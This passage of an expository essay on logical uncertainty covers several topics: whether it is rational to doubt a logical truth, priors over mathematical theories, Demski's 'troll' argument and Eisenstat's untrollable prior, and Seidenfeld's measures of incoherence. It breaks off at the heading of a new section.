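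## Is it irrational to be unsure of what follows from what one knows?

Pettigrew's norm lets a person leave an impossible situation open until she rules it out, but it doesn't specify how hard she should try to rule it out. Savage's remark about π shows that trying harder is not always better. Suppose a quiz pays $1 for naming a remote digit of π. A guess is right one time in ten, so guessing is worth 10 cents on average. Computing the digit first raises this to $1, so the computation is worth at most 90 cents. If it takes $2 worth of time and electricity, anyone who does it ends up $1.10 worse off, on average, than someone who guesses. Yet the laws of probability require even the guesser to be certain of the correct digit, and she can't responsibly become certain without computing it.

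Savage did not blame people for guessing, and in the passage quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), he called some departures from the theory "inevitable, and some even laudable". He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

Treating computing as one more option with a price doesn't make this allowance, because a coherent agent is already certain of the digit and so expects to win the dollar anyway. Computing is therefore worth nothing to her, and she should refuse to pay even a cent for it. Only an agent who is unsure of the result can put a sensible value on the calculation, and the standard laws don't allow her to be unsure.

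### The value of free information

An agent who counts personal possibilities can be unsure of the result of her reasoning. Pettigrew, following a suggestion by Hacking, therefore uses a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 to assess the value of that reasoning. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Suppose a person has to choose an option on Wednesday, and on Tuesday she can learn which of several results E₁, …, E_k is true. Let a be the option she would choose without this information and aᵢ the option she would choose after learning Eᵢ. If c(w) is her present credence in world w, and u(a, w) is how good option a would be in that world, then

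Σ_w c(w) u(a, w) ≤ Σ_i Σ_{w in Eᵢ} c(w) u(aᵢ, w).

The left side is the expected value of choosing without the information, and the right side is the expected value of choosing with it. For each result Eᵢ, she would choose aᵢ because it has the highest expected value given Eᵢ, so aᵢ does at least as well on average as a across the worlds where Eᵢ is true. Adding up all the results gives the theorem. The theorem assumes that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the option with the highest expected value.

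The proof doesn't require the worlds to be logically possible, so it also applies to the student checking Peirce's law. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $10 if the law is a tautology and loses $10 if it isn't. She starts with a credence of 0.4, so she would refuse the bet. The table shows how her position changes if each row she completes comes out T.

| Rows completed | Credence that the law is a tautology | Expected profit if she decides now | Value of completing the next row |
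|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $0 (she refuses) | $1.20 |
| 1 | 0.59 | $1.76 | $2.35 |
| 2 | 0.77 | $5.38 | $1.54 |
| 3 | 0.91 | $8.18 | $0.91 |
| 4 | 1 | $10.00 | – |

If the rows took no time or effort, she should complete all four. But reasoning takes both, and Pettigrew's rule is that she ought to do it if the expected gain is worth more than the time and effort. If each row takes 10 cents' worth of effort, she should still finish the table, and we can criticize her if she doesn't. If each row takes $1 worth, she should complete three and then accept the bet without checking the fourth. She would then be rationally unsure of a tautology that she knows how to prove.

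Pettigrew gives a similar theorem for accuracy: a person never expects free information to make her credences less accurate. The student's credence of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and completing the table would reduce this to zero. Whether this improvement is worth ten minutes depends on how much she cares about accuracy, so Pettigrew needs an exchange rate between accuracy and practical benefits.

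This approach fits many ordinary judgments. We expect a competent adult to be certain that "not (A or B)" implies "not A", because she could work it out almost at once. Pettigrew has proved De Morgan's laws (which relate "not" to "and" and "or") about a hundred times, so he thinks it would be irrational for him to doubt them. A first-year student might reasonably doubt them, because proving them would take her much more effort.

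The approach is less demanding for people whose credences fit many sets of weights, because Pettigrew holds that reasoning is obligatory only if it is worth the effort by every set that fits. Suppose again that someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C means "A or B". One set of weights that fits her credences puts half the weight on all three being true and half on all three being false. By those weights, noticing what C means would change none of her credences, so it is worth no effort. She therefore has no obligation to notice it, even if doing so would be very valuable by the other sets.

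### Deciding whether to calculate

Suppose the quiz contestant thinks computing the digit is equally likely to cost 50 cents or $2. The average cost, $1.25, is more than the 90 cents she would gain, so without further information she should guess. If she could learn the cost first, half the time it would turn out to be 50 cents, and she would compute the digit and come out 40 cents ahead. Learning the cost is therefore worth 20 cents to her. But working this out also took a calculation, and she could have asked beforehand whether that calculation was worth doing.

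She could ask the same question about each calculation in turn. If she had to answer every question by calculating, she would never start. In this example the stakes fall from 90 cents to 20 cents in one step, so the next question probably isn't worth asking. An observer could tell her to stop and guess, but she wouldn't be following that advice if she first worked out whether it was correct.

This kind of regress may be the paradox Savage suspected. Under the original theory, the contestant had to know the digit. The amended theory lets her guess if computing it isn't worth the effort, but to comply fully she would have to work out whether it is, and that calculation could also be wasteful.

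Pettigrew can avoid the regress by using his rule only to judge people, not as a procedure for them to follow. Checking the next row is then either worth the student's effort or not, even if nobody works out which. But the expected value of checking it follows logically from her credences and aims, and she may not have worked out what follows. Calculating the figures in the table would take her longer than checking Peirce's law. If we excuse her for not knowing the law, it is unclear why we should blame her for not knowing what her credences imply about the value of checking it.

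Any real reasoner has to stop the regress by doing something without first calculating whether to do it. In 1989 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald showed how a program could do this with a simple rule. They treated each step of a search as an action, and defined its value as the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from the delay. To estimate this quickly, the program values each step as if it were the last one before the choice. It takes the step with the highest estimate, and stops when no estimate is above zero. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that examined more positions, although both used the same formula to evaluate a position.

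The rule of treating each step as the last can fail badly when steps are useful only in combination. Suppose a program wins $1 if it correctly says whether the sum of two remote digits of π is odd or even, and each digit costs 20 cents to compute. Computing either digit alone leaves the program's credence in "even" at 1/2, so the first step seems worthless and the program never takes it. But computing both digits costs 40 cents and raises the expected prize from 50 cents to $1. Russell and Wefald recognized that the rule is not defensible in general. A program could look two steps ahead, but that would take longer and would still miss steps that are useful only in combinations of three.

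Following the rule also doesn't establish that it is the right one to use. A designer can test several rules on thousands of games and spread the effort of testing over every later game. This is a good reason to trust the rule that performs best at Othello, but the designer also had to decide when to stop testing. Experience with similar problems helps little with a question such as whether P = NP, because nobody has a record of how often a week's work improves the answer.

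### Omniscience as an ideal

Other philosophers think that anyone who is unsure of a logical truth is less than fully rational, even if it was sensible to stop calculating. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, writes that the view that an *ideally* rational person must be logically omniscient is very popular among Bayesians. Smithies (2015) defends this view in detail in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*.

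Smithies has to explain why rationality should require omniscience about logic but not about everything else. The philosopher Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if knowing all of logic is an ideal we can approach, so is knowing all the facts. Smithies answers by imagining a demon who deceives someone. If the demon feeds her false sensory experiences, she ends up with many false beliefs but may still be reasoning perfectly well. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality.

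He also uses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly has seen a grizzly cub close by and knows that being close to one is dangerous, but she never concludes that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being close to a cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither of them realizes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Removing every mistake like Kelly's would not let Cherry know where the cub was, but Christensen argues that it would eventually lead to logical omniscience.

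Both examples involve logic that almost anyone can follow. Pettigrew could say that Kelly's inference would have taken her almost no effort and might have saved her life, so she had no excuse for missing it. If the demon had hidden only a remote digit of π from its victim, few people would think it had made her less rational. The argument therefore depends on Christensen's step from removing easy mistakes to removing all of them, and someone who thinks the effort of reasoning matters need not accept that step.

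Smithies supports that step with an account of what justifies beliefs about logic. In his view, experience justifies empirical beliefs, but the logical facts themselves justify logical beliefs. Someone who proves a theorem and someone who guesses it therefore have equal justification for being certain of it. But the first person's belief rests on good reasoning, while the second could just as easily have guessed something false. On this account, Ben had a justification for believing "left" before he traced the blueprint, and tracing it enabled him to use that justification.

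An obvious objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. There are infinitely many logical truths, and no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it is one. Smithies replies that people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, are irrational even though they can't help it. We also have ideals of morality, scientific understanding and chess that no human can reach. He distinguishes a "thin" sense of "ought", which only states a standard, from a "thick" sense that makes praise and blame appropriate. Ben ought, in the thin sense, to be certain of "left", but we can't blame him for being unsure.

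### Advice for people who fall short

The reply about chess and morality shows that an impossible ideal can make sense, but following it may still be a bad idea. Christensen imagines proving a fairly complex theorem and checking the proof several times. If he were certain of the theorem, he should be willing to bet his house against a nickel that the proof was correct. But taking that bet would be foolish, since anyone who makes mistakes and regularly accepts such bets will eventually lose a house.

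Smithies agrees that by ordinary standards, which take human limitations into account, a person should refuse the bet, although by ideal standards she should accept it. He compares her to a squash player in an example from the philosopher Gary Watson. Ideally the player, who has just lost a humiliating match, would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with his racquet if he went near him, so he should leave the court at once.

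Having credences closer to the ideal ones isn't always better. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 denials of theorems, all so complicated that a person can't tell them apart better than chance. An ideal agent would give each theorem a credence of 1 and each denial 0. A person who gives all 100 a credence of 0.5 has a total squared error of 25. If she copies the ideal agent's certainty by guessing which are theorems and giving each a credence of 1 or 0, her expected error is about 50. Smithies concludes that people approach the ideal by reasoning more like an ideal agent, not by having credences closer to that agent's.

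He therefore takes ordinary standards to require that people choose the best options, by the ideal ranking, among those they can choose on the basis of good enough reasoning. This gives the right answer about the house, but a person who wants to know how confident to be still has to find out how reliable her reasoning is, and the ideal credence doesn't help her with that because it is always 1 for a theorem. The ideal doesn't help Savage's contestant either. An ideal agent would name the digit at once, but the contestant wastes her money if she tries to do as well by computing it.

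Christensen describes a case where the ideal itself may be wrong. He proves a theorem T after having coffee with his friend Jocko. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee that makes 99% of them prone to errors in reasoning. The victims notice nothing except unusually sweaty palms, and his palms are sweaty. If he must be certain of T, he must also be certain that he hasn't come to believe T falsely through a mistake. Dismissing the colleague's warning on those grounds would seem dogmatic.

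Smithies replies that the warning leaves the justification for being certain of T intact but prevents a fallible person from using it properly, because the habits that would make him certain after a good proof would also make him certain after a bad one. Mattias Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues that ignoring such evidence would be dogmatic even for an agent who never makes mistakes. He also thinks Smithies's reply leads people to irrationally credit themselves with luck. For example, someone might have to conclude that the drug probably impaired her reasoning but that she happened to reach the truth anyway. Skipper concludes that even ideal rationality doesn't require logical omniscience.

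His argument is more troubling for Smithies than the house bet. Human limitations can explain why a person should refuse that bet, but not why an infallible agent should take the warning seriously. Smithies could still reply that T rules out a false belief in T, whatever the colleague says. That is true, but the agent also has to decide whether someone has drugged her, which she can't settle by logic.

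### Unlimited agents and unfinished commitments

Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of agents with no limits on computing or memory. Such agents can reason instantly and without effort, so by Good's theorem they should work out every logical truth that bears on their decisions. The accuracy version of the theorem extends this to all other logical truths. Observation may still take them time or effort, so they need not know every fact. Since no algorithm can identify all the logical truths, these agents would have to be more powerful than any computer.

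Pettigrew and Smithies therefore agree about unlimited agents, and probably about what Ben should bet, but they disagree about whether Ben has a defect. If tracing the blueprint would take more effort than it is worth, Pettigrew finds nothing irrational in Ben's uncertainty, whereas Smithies sees an excusable shortfall. They would also disagree about an agent who could observe everything without effort. By Pettigrew's reasoning, that agent should learn all the facts as well, so the difference between logic and observation that Foley questioned would only be a difference in how much effort each takes. Smithies thinks the difference would remain, because beliefs about logic and beliefs based on observation get their justification from different sources.

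The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished what a person is committed to from how well she lives up to it. On his view, anyone who fully accepts a blueprint is committed to everything that follows from it, much as someone who signs a contract is bound by clauses she hasn't read. Ben is committed to "left", but his performance falls short because he hasn't traced the path. When he traces it, he fulfills a commitment he already had. *The problem of logical omniscience, the preface paradox, and doxastic commitments* (Skovgaard-Olsen, 2017) applies a related distinction by Robert Brandom, between the commitments a person acknowledges and those that follow from them.

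Levi's distinction explains why Ben's opponent can hold him to the blueprint. Once she shows him the path, he can't reply that he never accepted where it led. The distinction also allows the laws of probability to apply in full to his commitments while he remains unsure of the answer. But Ben still has to decide what to pay for a ticket on the left-hand chute before he finishes tracing. His commitments imply that the ticket is worth $1, and Levi's distinction doesn't determine how much less he should offer.

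## Can an agent start with a prior over mathematics and update on proofs?

Ben still needs a price for his ticket. Ann could price hers by starting with a prior over the machines that might be in the box and updating it with each ball she saw. Since the 1960s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to construct a similar prior over mathematics, which an agent could update with each proof it found.

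### Probability over complete theories

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence about whole numbers is a *theorem* if it follows from the axioms and *refutable* if its negation does. In 1931 Gödel showed that some sentences are neither. For example, if the axioms are true, the claim that they never lead to a contradiction is neither a theorem nor refutable.

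A *complete theory* is a consistent set of sentences that contains either each sentence or its negation. An agent could spread its probability over the complete theories, and its credence in a sentence would be the total probability of the theories that contain it. When it learned something new, it would discard the theories that contradicted it and scale up the probabilities of the rest, as the student did with her 64 worlds.

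Such credences are always coherent. The converse is also a theorem, which Yuan attributes to Gaifman. If an agent is certain of the axioms and has coherent credences, those credences match some probability distribution over the *models* of the axioms, the structures where the axioms are true.

But if every complete theory in the agent's pool contains the Peano axioms, every one also contains all their theorems, so a new proof rules out none of them. The agent is logically omniscient and can be unsure only of sentences that the axioms leave open. It could still learn that Peano arithmetic is consistent, to take Yuan's example, and discard the models where that is false. Only approximations of such a prior are useful to someone like Ben, because a program that has not yet found the contradiction in an impossible theory will treat that theory as possible.

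### Ways to build the prior

The idea of putting probabilities on all the sentences of a language with "every" and "some" goes back to Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). He also introduced a condition that links general claims to their instances:

P(every number has property F) = the limit, as k grows, of P(0, 1, …, k all have F).

This condition is very strong in arithmetic. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. A calculation can confirm it for any particular even number, so for every k, a coherent agent is certain that it holds for the first k even numbers. Gaifman's condition then requires the agent to be certain of the whole conjecture, even if no proof of it exists.

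Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accept this result. Their priors give every true sentence of pure arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one 0, so only empirical sentences, such as "the 13th toss lands heads", can have probabilities in between. They prove that, under general conditions, two agents who give 0 to the same sentences will almost certainly come to agree about empirical sentences as evidence accumulates. They also prove that a prior which gives 0 to fewer consistent sentences must be more complex to define. No program can produce estimates that converge to the priors' values for pure arithmetic, because arithmetical truth would then be definable in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

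Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that could also become confident of general laws. They combined Gaifman's condition with a principle they credit to Antoine Augustin Cournot, that anything possible should have a probability above 0. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 that all ravens are black. By Gaifman's condition, its credence that the first k ravens are all black falls towards 0.1 as k grows. After it has seen k black ravens, its credence in the law is

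P(all are black | the first k are black) = 0.1 / P(the first k are black),

which rises towards 1. Hutter and colleagues prove that priors with both properties exist, and construct some. They had to weaken Cournot's principle, because its strongest form conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For instance, "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction" is consistent with the axioms, so the strong principle gives it a positive probability. But a calculation can show of any particular proof that it doesn't end in a contradiction, so Gaifman's condition gives it 0.

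In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) builds a complete theory at random. A simple process generates sentences one at a time and discards any that contradict those already in the theory. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever enters the theory. A logical truth never contradicts anything, so it is sure to enter eventually. If A has entered and B follows from A, nothing that contradicts B can enter, so B will enter too. Demski uses arguments like these to show that the probabilities obey the usual laws.

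No program can follow this process exactly, because there is no general method for telling whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski's program instead makes repeated attempts, in each of which it adds random sentences, searches for contradictions for a limited time, removes a sentence if it finds a contradiction, and stops when the theory contains either A or "not A". The time limit rises with every attempt, and the share of attempts that end with A approaches the prior probability of A. In *Prior over assertions* (2009), Demski had already acknowledged that such approximations would not be efficient. But they do behave somewhat like a person. If a proof is too long to find in the time available, the program evaluates the sentence by how well it fits the evidence, as it does any other unproved sentence.

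Unlike the priors of Hutter and colleagues, Demski's doesn't become certain of a general law as instances accumulate. Its random theory can contain "some number lacks F" and also "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on for every number, since no finite set of these sentences is contradictory. As k grows, the credence that the first k numbers all have F might therefore fall only to 0.15. If the credence in the law started at 0.1, learning these instances would never raise it above 0.1/0.15, or 2/3.

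Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014) focuses more on speed. A participant in the forum discussion *Logics for mindbuilding* describes the paper's algorithm as "not merely computable but tractable" and notes that it assigns probabilities to a given set of sentences. Any algorithm that can do this for any set of sentences must miss some of the logical relations between them, because no program can compute credences that respect all those relations.

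### Why no program can compute it

Suppose a program could calculate, to any accuracy, a coherent set of credences that gave every Peano axiom a credence of 1. We could use it to build a complete theory:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic, for example by length and then alphabetically.
2. The credences in the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Calculate both with increasing accuracy until one is definitely above 1/3, and keep that sentence.
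3. For each later sentence φ, let C be the conjunction of everything kept so far, and let m be the credence in C. By coherence, P(C and φ) + P(C and not-φ) = m, so at least one of the two is m/2 or more. Calculate until one is definitely above m/3, and keep φ or not-φ accordingly.

The threshold of a third guarantees that each search ends. A procedure that searched for the larger credence might never finish, because two equal credences would match at every decimal place it checked.

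After n sentences, the credence that all the kept sentences are true is above 1/3ⁿ, so it is never 0. A coherent agent gives any contradiction a credence of 0, so the kept sentences never contradict each other or the axioms. The procedure therefore never keeps the negation of a theorem, and since it settles every sentence, it keeps every theorem. We would then have a program that could tell whether any given sentence belonged to a particular complete theory containing Peano arithmetic.

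Gödel's work, as strengthened by the logician Barkley Rosser in 1936, shows that no such program exists if Peano arithmetic is consistent. A *sorter* would be a program that answers "yes" to every theorem, "no" to every refutable sentence, and either "yes" or "no" to every other sentence. Given a sorter, a programmer could write a program D that runs it on the sentence "D prints 0", then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

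If the sorter answers yes, D prints 1. Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing D's finite run, so it can refute "D prints 0", and the sorter should have answered no. If the sorter answers no, D prints 0. Peano arithmetic can prove that too, so the sorter should have answered yes. A sorter is therefore impossible. So is a program that decides which sentences belong to a complete theory containing Peano arithmetic, because it would be a sorter.

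Demski gives a shorter argument in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. If an agent gives every theorem a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0, a program that could calculate those credences even roughly could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. Relaxing the other laws of probability therefore wouldn't help. Any agent with computable credences must be less than certain of some theorems or give some refutable sentences a credence above 0.

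### Settling for simple logic

A natural fallback is a computable prior that satisfies only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check with truth tables. Like Garber's calculator, the prior treats a sentence that begins with "every" as atomic, so the agent starts out unsure of most theorems. The agent then conditions on each theorem when it sees the proof, and its credences move a little closer to those of an omniscient agent.

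*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how updating a prior over mathematics on proofs can fail. Demski imagines a "troll" who chooses which proofs to show the agent. The troll never shows anything false, but can push the agent's credence in an undecided sentence up and down forever.

The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, goes as follows. To keep the details short, assume that a program can calculate the agent's credences exactly, and that every sentence starts with a credence above 0 unless truth tables rule it out. Let x be a sentence that the axioms leave open. To lower the agent's credence in x, the troll takes these steps:

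1. Search through the theorems for a theorem t such that P(t | x) is at most 1/2. There must be one. If P(t | x) were above 1/2 for every theorem, it would be below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, and comparing these credences with 1/2 would make a sorter.
2. Show the agent a proof of "x implies t". This is easy, because t is a theorem and any sentence implies it.
3. Wait for the agent to condition on "x implies t" and discard the possibility that x is true and t is false. It loses at least half the weight on x and none of the weight on not-x.
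4. Start again with the agent's new credences. They are still computable, so there must be another suitable theorem.

For example, suppose the agent starts with these credences:

| | t is true | t is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x is false | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The proof of "x implies t" removes the 0.25 at the top right, so the credence in x falls from 1/2 to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. A proof of t itself would have removed both numbers in the right-hand column and left the credence in x at 1/2. The troll misleads the agent by proving "x implies t", which is a weak consequence of t, and withholding t.

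Each round at least halves the odds on x, so ten rounds bring a credence of 1/2 down to 1/1,025 or less. To raise the credence, the troll uses the same method on not-x, finding a theorem s that looks doubtful if x is false and proving "not-x implies s". Enough of these proofs raise the credence above 0.999, and the troll can then lower it again. No proof or refutation of x will stop this, because the axioms leave x open. The same method works on many sentences that the axioms do settle. The troll can keep the agent's credence in a theorem close to 0 until the agent sees a proof of it.

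Each of the agent's updates looks reasonable by itself. Demski compares them to how some people react to the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the same size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a standard principle about sets, and these people trust the axiom less when they learn what it implies. The agent likewise learns that x has a consequence it found unlikely.

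Demski originally hoped to do better by having the agent condition on "t has a proof" rather than on t, using a prior under which provable sentences are true, so that the agent's earlier self would approve of its updates. But a troll can also manipulate this agent, by lowering its credence that x has no refutation. The agent believes that true sentences have no refutation, so its credence in x can't be higher than its credence that x has no refutation, and falls too. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called this model of limited reasoning "highly questionable".

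### Misleading proofs without a troll

Most agents will never meet a troll, but they have to choose which proofs to look for next. Demski mainly worries that an agent could mislead itself by working through true theorems in an unlucky order. A reader of the post suggested that a program could always follow "x implies t" with "not-x implies t". Together they amount to a proof of t, so the credence in x would move much less. This precaution is sensible for one sentence, but the agent would need an order that is safe for all the sentences it cares about at once.

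Another possible defense is to account for where the proofs come from. We learn less about a ball pit from seeing someone pull out ten red balls if we know he was looking for red ones. An agent that expected to see mostly evidence against x could similarly discount it. Demski had not found a good way to model this, and his *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketched a result suggesting that trolling is too easy for some defenses of this kind to work. One reason is that a troll with little computing power doesn't have to halve the odds each time. If each proof lowered them by only 1%, 459 proofs would still lower them a hundredfold.

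### No correct hypothesis

Demski and Garrabrant attribute these swings to the lack of any correct hypothesis in the prior. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume *realizability*, which means that one of the agent's initial hypotheses is true. Without it, an agent's credences may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them. If the tosses go on forever, heads will almost certainly go from ten ahead to ten behind and back again repeatedly, and the agent will become more than 99.9% sure of each wrong hypothesis in turn.

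In mathematics, a hypothesis assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that obeys the truth tables, and it is correct if it makes every theorem of Peano arithmetic true. Let w be the total weight that a computable prior gives to the correct hypotheses. The sorter argument shows that w must be 0. If w were positive, the total weight of the hypotheses not yet ruled out would fall towards w as the agent conditioned on one theorem after another. Eventually that total would be less than w/0.9, so the correct hypotheses would have more than 90% of it. The agent's credence would then be above 0.9 in every theorem and below 0.1 in every refutable sentence, which would give us a sorter.

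If w were above 0, no troll could keep the agent's credence in x swinging forever. Each proof would remove weight from x, from not-x or from both, but the total weight could never fall below w. The weight on x and the total weight would each approach a limit, and so would the agent's credence, which is the weight on x divided by the total. Because w is actually 0, both weights can shrink towards 0, and their ratio then depends on the order in which the agent sees the proofs.

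### A prior that resists trolls

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that blocks the troll. Like Demski's 2012 prior, it draws sentences at random and rejects contradictions. The draws come from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence positive probability. But this prior checks for contradictions only with truth tables, so a program can calculate its credences to any accuracy.

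Eisenstat's main innovation was to treat the random sequence as the order in which the agent will learn the sentences. Suppose the fifth theorem the agent sees is t. Under the older approach, the agent would condition on t being true, or equivalently on t appearing somewhere in the sequence. Under Eisenstat's, the agent conditions on t being the fifth sentence. It then expects the sixth to be a fresh draw from μ, excluding any sentence that truth tables show to contradict the first five.

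While x remains undecided, x itself might therefore come next, with a probability of at least μ(x). The same is true of not-x, so

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not-x).

If μ gives x and not-x a probability of 0.001 each, the agent's credence in x stays between 0.001 and 0.999 until x is settled, whatever the troll proves. The troll can still lower the credence within that range by proving "x implies t", because the agent might later learn not-t, which would now rule out x.

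The agent's credences also settle down eventually. Take the same x, and choose a finite list of sentences that includes x and is long enough that the sentences outside it have a total probability below 0.00001. The chance that one of those outside sentences comes up before x is less than 1%. Apart from that 1%, the agent's credence in x depends only on which combinations of truth values are still possible for the sentences on the list. There are finitely many combinations, so the agent eventually stops ruling them out, and after that its credence in x can hardly change.

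The limit of the agent's credences depends on which sentences it eventually learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If it learns every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its credences approach a coherent distribution over complete theories that contain the axioms. A computable procedure can therefore approach one of the ideal priors by updating on proofs, even though no program can compute such a prior.

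However, the protection against trolls is weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sentences can have a probability of 0.001 or more. For a long, complicated sentence, μ(x) may be so small that the limits on P(x) let it move almost anywhere between 0 and 1 before it settles.

The prior also relies on false assumptions about where proofs come from. The agent expects to learn eventually whether each sentence is true, although the axioms leave some undecided. It expects every new theorem to be a random draw from μ, however many theorems it has seen, so it never learns what kind of theorem its source tends to produce. The prior gives correct hypotheses no more weight than any other computable prior does. The agent's credences settle because earlier theorems affect later draws only through the contradictions they create.

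Drawing one sentence at a time is another limitation, because some theories, including Peano arithmetic, have infinitely many axioms. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modification of Demski's 2012 prior that draws random programs instead of sentences. Each program can print an infinite list of sentences, so the prior can give some infinite lists positive probability, as Alex Appel explains in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. Appel then looks for a similar extension of Eisenstat's prior. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* nonetheless calls logical induction, which also resists trolls but is not exactly a Bayesian prior, "still the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

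## What standard could a reasoner with limited computation meet instead?

No program can compute credences that respect every consequence of Peano arithmetic, so any standard that a real reasoner could meet has to tolerate some incoherence. I. J. Good called estimates that change as a calculation goes on "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that these estimates don't fully satisfy the usual laws of probability because satisfying them also takes computation, and a limited reasoner may not have enough.

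De Finetti's test shows whether a set of probabilities is coherent, but not how far it is from coherence. Seidenfeld and colleagues observe that rounding a coherent set of probabilities to two decimal places may expose a person to a Dutch book. Rounding to ten places may do so too, though it is hardly a fault. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore also ask how incoherent a person is.

### Degrees of incoherence

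Their measure divides the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by the amount at stake. Suppose again that Ann has a credence of 0.6 in "left" and 0.6 in "right", and pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so her sure loss of 20 cents is one-sixth of the amount at stake. If both credences were 0.51, she would spend $1.02 and lose 2 cents, or about one-fiftieth.

This version breaks down when logic alone settles the bet. Suppose the student sells someone a $1 ticket on Peirce's law for 60 cents. The law is a tautology, so she has to pay out and loses 40 cents. That is also the most she could lose on the ticket, so her rate is 1, and it would still be 1 if she had charged 99 cents. For such cases Seidenfeld and colleagues divide by the size of the bet, here $1. They call the result the *neutral rate*. If the true value of a quantity is the constant c and a person's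 estimate is p, her neutral rate is

|c − p|.

A true statement has the value 1 and a false one has the value 0. A credence of 0.6 in a true statement therefore scores 0.4, and a credence of 0.99 scores 0.01.

Calculation can lower the score. Seidenfeld and colleagues return to the example of a point that lands at random inside a circle. The point has a probability of 2/π, or about 0.637, of falling in the square whose corners touch the circle. A computer can estimate this number by the *Monte Carlo* method, choosing many random points and counting how many fall in the square. Someone who starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely has an estimate of 0.5, so her neutral rate is 0.137. If 60 of the first 100 points fall in the square, Bayes' rule moves her estimate to 61/102, or 0.598, and her rate drops to 0.039. After n points, her estimate is typically off by about 0.48/√n.

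Her starting credences were incoherent, since the only coherent opinion about 2/π is certainty of its exact value. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if she updates by Bayes' rule, her likelihoods are coherent, and she rules out no value at the start, her credences will still almost surely concentrate around the true value, and her neutral rate will approach 0. They also show that Bayesian formulas can keep an incoherent person from increasing her rate of sure loss. Suppose her credences in three exclusive alternatives, one of which must be true, add up to less than 1. She can price a bet on the third against the first, canceled if the second is true, at p₃/(p₁ + p₃) without increasing that rate.

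### The Statistician's Stooge

Good had suggested a way to avoid incoherence by giving the statistician an assistant who hides things from her. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' version, this "Statistician's Stooge" draws a circle of radius √2 and the square with corners at (±1, ±1). After choosing each random point, he checks whether both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and tells her only "inside" or "outside". She knows that he is checking some region, but not which one. For her, the chance of "inside" is an ordinary unknown, like the bias of a coin, so she can have a coherent prior over it.

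They suppose that the Stooge chooses 10^16 points and finds that a proportion 0.63661977236 of them fall inside. The statistician's credence is then above 0.999 that the chance lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the chance is 2/π, so he can report that, by her credences, the sixth decimal of π is almost certainly 2. (Choosing that many points would take about four months at a billion a second. A well-known series for π gives the same digit in a few lines of arithmetic.)

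The objection is that her credences stay coherent only because she ignores evidence. Statisticians usually accept a principle of *total evidence*, under which they should use everything relevant that they know. The shape of the region is clearly relevant, since the Stooge needs it to tell which points are inside. If he told her the shape, she could work out that the chance was 2/π, and her prior over that chance would be incoherent again. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that it is unclear how she could describe what she does and doesn't know about π precisely enough for the Stooge to choose a suitable substitute. For a question such as whether P = NP, nobody knows of a random experiment he could run.

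They prefer to admit that the statistician is incoherent and to reduce her rate of incoherence. This is more honest, but she can't use the neutral rate to decide what to believe now, because she can calculate her rate for a statement only if she already knows whether the statement is true. Nor should she try to minimize its expected value. The rate measures the plain distance from the truth, so she could lower its expected value by being more certain than is justified. The rate is more useful for judging a method of calculation whose answers we can check.

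*Probabilistic numerics* puts this idea into practice. It treats the answer to a numerical problem as an unknown quantity and each step of the calculation as data about it. For example, π is the area under the curve 4/(1 + x²) between 0 and 1. A program might calculate the curve's height at only five evenly spaced points and assume that the curve varies between them like a random, jagged path. Its best estimate of the area is then 3.131, the same as the trapezoid rule gives, with a standard error of about 0.08. The true value is well within that margin because the real curve is much smoother than a jagged path. Someone using the estimate can decide from the standard error whether to calculate more points. Methods like this answer particular numerical questions, but most questions about what a description of the world implies don't involve a curve whose height can be calculated.

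### A market in sentences

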